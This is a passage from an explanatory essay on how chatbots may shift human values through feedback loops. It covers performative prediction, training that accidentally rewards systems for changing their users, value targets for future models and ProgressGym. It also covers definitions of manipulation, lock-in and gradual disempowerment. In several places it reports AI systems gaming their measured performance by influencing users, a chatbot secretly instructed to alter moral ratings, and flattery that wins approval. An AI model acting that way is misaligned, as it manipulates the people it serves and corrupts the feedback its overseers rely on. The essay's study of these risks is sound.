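The theory is hard to apply directly to chatbots. A neural network's error doesn't usually have the simple bowl shape that the condition requires, which is one reason *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) redefines stability in terms of a network's predictions instead of its internal settings. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a model always produces the same data, no matter when a developer releases it. But people remember earlier models, so users would respond differently to a model released in 2036 than to the same model released today.

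Even so, the theory shows why a developer shouldn't treat stability as proof that a model has learned people's real values. If users adopted whatever position a model expressed, every position would be stable, including ones they would now find repugnant. Accurate predictions aren't proof either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape outcomes while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from those outcomes.

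### How training can reward influence by accident

A developer can unintentionally reward a system for influencing its users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike point out that an incentive to change users exists whenever changing them would improve a system's measured performance. The incentive stays hidden as long as the training method can't learn to exploit it, but a seemingly harmless change to the method can reveal it.

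One experiment used a program that repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each averaging zero. The intended solution is to guess zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to guess. Programs trained in the ordinary way ignored this shortcut.

The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of success had not changed, but selection could now favour programs that had made their own future easier, and many of them took the shortcut. In a simulated news recommender, the same kind of selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

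A company could create a similar incentive if it gave different versions of its chatbot to different groups of users for several months and kept the one with the highest ratings at the end. That version might have won by answering better or by changing what its users wanted.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving programs between copies of the environment, so that none stayed in one copy long enough to benefit from the changes it made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. They also caution that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences is different from one with an incentive to preserve them. A system with an incentive to preserve preferences might discourage users from changing their minds when they meet a good argument.

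### Possible targets for the next model

Developers therefore have to choose which values a model should learn. Modern chatbots couldn't have shaped values recorded before they existed, so a company could train mainly on text from before late 2022, or compare a new model's answers with surveys from those years. But such a record lacks any view that people have since formed for good reasons, and it gets older every year. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the time a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. A chatbot that kept serving those preferences would encourage patterns he might otherwise have come to question, and a model tied to the values of 2021 could do the same to a whole society. Machines had also already influenced the public by 2021, since recommender systems had been choosing much of what people saw for years.

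Training on people's current values lets living people decide which values later models learn. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order some. Obeying her respects her right to change her mind. But if the assistant had learned to soothe her worries about her health because this satisfied her more than encouragement to eat well, her new request would partly be the assistant's doing. *Constructive Alignment* adds that preferences recorded at any one time may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments, and this applies to current preferences as much as to old ones.

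A developer could instead aim for the values people would endorse on reflection. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Ideal observer theory in philosophy similarly relies on the judgement of someone fully informed, impartial and calm. This target could exclude a prejudice whether people inherited it or learned it from a chatbot.

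But nobody can reach that state of mind, which in one version of the theory requires knowing everything. So somebody has to estimate what people would conclude in it, and might well use an AI to do so. If two careful estimates disagreed, no observation could settle which was right.

AI could instead help people reflect for themselves. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes assistants that record their users' values in a form the users can inspect and dispute. The proposal is partly a response to value collapse, in which people drift from rich values towards a few simple ones that are easy to optimise. But the paper leaves as an open question how anyone could reliably tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation, which is the same difficulty that Bob and Diana raise.

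A written set of values is easier to inspect than any of these. It can also include rules about influence, so that the developer doesn't have to decide every moral question in advance. The list in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) permits influencing people through evidence, demonstration and sound argument, but prohibits exploiting their psychological weaknesses or nudging them towards conclusions without telling them. It also includes supporting people's ability to form their own beliefs.

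Under those rules, a chatbot could tell a woman what research has found about carers' health but couldn't play on her guilt. The rules don't determine how much of its answer should be about her health and how much about her father's wishes. Whoever interprets them has to choose, and strong post-training would apply that choice to every user. A panel of citizens might have more right to choose than a company does, but its members would probably use chatbots too, and those chatbots may have influenced their values.

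Good values in an AI model could also worsen people's own values. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which some people are selfish and others are willing to cooperate if they expect cooperation in return. A moral AI limits what its user can do, which makes the user's promise to cooperate credible, so the willing cooperators act on their preferences. But the commitment gives selfish people a material advantage, so selfishness spreads over time and people eventually stop using the moral AI. When people can refuse to deal with one another, cooperation can survive without this effect, although selfish people still gain in some outcomes. The result applies more to AI that acts on someone's behalf than to AI that gives advice, and no data support it yet.

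### Learning from the history of moral change

All these targets could carry today's moral mistakes into later models. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore suggests that models should learn how values change. A chatbot trained on people's values in 1800 might have defended slavery, while one that had learned from earlier moral change might have anticipated abolition.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, legal texts and other writing from 1221 to 2022. In these texts, attention to religion peaked in the sixteenth century, around the Reformation, and dropped sharply after the seventeenth. The researchers then trained Llama 3 models further on each century's writing, producing a small and a large model for each of nine centuries to stand in for the people of that time. They scored each model on 19 dimensions using about 5,100 questions on moral dilemmas,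 values and worldviews.

*ProgressGym* sets an AI three tasks: keeping up with values as they change from century to century, predicting values that haven't emerged yet, and taking part in a simulated feedback loop. In the loop, the AI learns from simulated people, who learn from its answers while also moving towards the next century's values. The score measures how close these people come to the values that later centuries held.

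One approach trained the AI on each century's preferences in turn. Another projected the trend forward and trained the AI on the result. If 30 per cent of people preferred an answer in one century and 40 per cent in the next, a simple projection for the third would be 50 per cent.

Neither approach was consistently better. In the feedback loop, a version of the projection method scored 39.0 and following current values scored 36.7 when both used a training method called direct preference optimisation. With a different training method, following current values scored 38.6, while projection damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. The texts were almost entirely in English, and the models' answers only partly reflected historical trends in values.

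The more basic objection is that moral change isn't always moral progress. Qiu and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming which direction is better, but their score counts a move towards the values of any later century as progress. If a society became crueller, an AI that had predicted the change would score higher.

Projection could also strengthen the feedback loop. Suppose the average view on the earlier 0-to-10 scale has fallen from 5 to 4.8 only because of chatbots. A developer who followed current values would aim for 4.8, while one who projected the trend would aim for 4.6, doubling the shift. To avoid this, the developer would have to learn the pattern of change from the years before chatbots, or separate AI's influence from other causes.

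### When influence is legitimate

Books, schools and television shaped people's values long before chatbots, and few people would call all of that influence wrong. Abolitionists' arguments helped turn people against slavery. An AI that never changed anyone's values couldn't pass on arguments like these.

Researchers usually distinguish manipulation from persuasion by intention, awareness or honesty. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and people's autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding in order to achieve a goal, and contrasts it with honest, rational argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs authentically. The report adds that researchers disagree about where the boundary lies.

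In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, a chatbot had hidden instructions to change people's moral ratings, which would count as manipulation under the second definition. The feedback loop is harder to judge, because a tilt in the model's answers may come from the training corpus without anyone having intended it, and each answer may be honest. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how to evaluate influence that has no identifiable human intention behind it.

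Whether people are aware of an influence is a better test for the loop than whether anyone intended it. In the experiments with biased writing suggestions, most participants said the suggestions hadn't influenced them. But full awareness is a hard standard to meet, since few people could name the teacher or book that gave them a particular value.

Asking people afterwards whether they endorse the change is not enough, because Bob would endorse his conspiracy theories. Requiring their approval in advance would be too strict, because Diana would refuse the nudge when tired and many children would refuse school.

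People who think chatbots are a special case point to their scale and shared origin. If 1,000 teachers each leaned about 10 points one way or the other, independently of each other, their average lean would typically be about 0.3 points (10 ÷ √1,000), because most of the leanings would cancel out. If all their pupils learned from one chatbot with a typical lean instead, the average lean would be 10 points.

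Teachers aren't independent of one another, so this contrast is too neat. They may share a national curriculum, just as millions of Brazilians watched the same soap operas on television. Writers also learn from earlier writers and then influence later ones, so culture has always contained feedback loops. Chatbots differ from these older influences in degree. The important differences are how many independent sources people still have and how easily outsiders can detect a shared slant. A slant is harder to detect when the answers are private.

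A small lean in a chatbot's answers that its company measures and publishes is easier to defend than a large one that nobody has looked for, even if every answer is honest. Publishing it would let users discount the lean or choose another chatbot, but the lean could still do harm because people can shift towards a bias they know about.

A developer that can't decide which values are right could still limit how its model changes users' values. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Kanwal and Tran to treat alignment as regulating AI's influence on how preferences evolve. For example, a chatbot might give the best case for more than one option before recommending any, or its developer might regularly test whether users' values diverge from those of comparable people who use a different version. Such rules still involve a moral judgement that people should form their values through reasons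 they can examine.

### Could a mistaken set of values become permanent?

The choice of target would matter most if no one could revise it later. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns that advanced AI could allow one set of values to dominate for an extremely long time. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a more technical case that an institution run by AI might keep its founding values for much longer than any state or church has. Values have changed in the past partly because leaders die, institutions drift from their original purposes and rivals replace them. Software doesn't age, and a computer can copy it exactly and correct errors in the copies.

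Such permanence would be dangerous even if today's values contained no obvious mistakes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that human values are always incomplete, because people can't specify everything they care about at any one time. Its example is an AI system built in 2026 that gives too little weight to the possible sentience of digital minds. By 2050, people might recognise this as a serious omission but find the systems too entrenched to modify.

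This differs from the lock-in threshold in the mathematical model of false beliefs, above which people become too confident to learn. Here, people still learn but can no longer change the systems that hold power. This can happen without the feedback loop, which could even work against it, because a model that developers keep retraining on current values changes as the public's values change. A fixed written target or an old corpus carries more risk of lock-in than training on current values, which carries more risk of drift.

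*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without anyone planning it. The economy, the state and culture have served people partly because they depended on people's work and participation. In culture, people had to create ideas and pass them on, which limited the spread of ideas that badly harmed those who held them. If AI systems did more to create, select and spread ideas, ideas could flourish without benefiting anyone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradually losing human influence over the economy, the state and culture could lead to an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden advance in AI or an openly hostile AI system.

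*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because AI development depends on factories, electricity, investment and functioning governments. If institutions decayed as far as the scenario describes, AI progress might slow down too. That would weaken the case for total disempowerment, but values could still drift a long way before progress slowed.

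Competition between models could also prevent lock-in. Companies give their models different values, as the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5 on political questions suggests, and users who dislike one model can switch to another. But rival companies train on much of the same web, so their models may share leanings that users can't avoid by switching. Companies also compete for users' approval, which rewards telling people what they want to hear.

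New generations have often rejected their parents' values, and they might reject values they associate with their parents' chatbots. However, young people would also talk with chatbots before they had much experience of their own. Generational change protects a society only if young people can find ideas that the dominant models don't favour.

New experience, such as caring for a frail parent, is harder to exclude, and wars, illnesses and inventions will raise questions that are not answered in any earlier corpus. But if people can't influence the systems that make decisions, changing their minds won't affect what those systems do.

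Companies now replace their leading models within months and can change a model's values with each release. Permanent lock-in would require AI systems far more powerful and durable than today's chatbots. Until such systems exist, the argument gives developers a reason to make any target they choose easy to revise and to let people outside the company challenge it.
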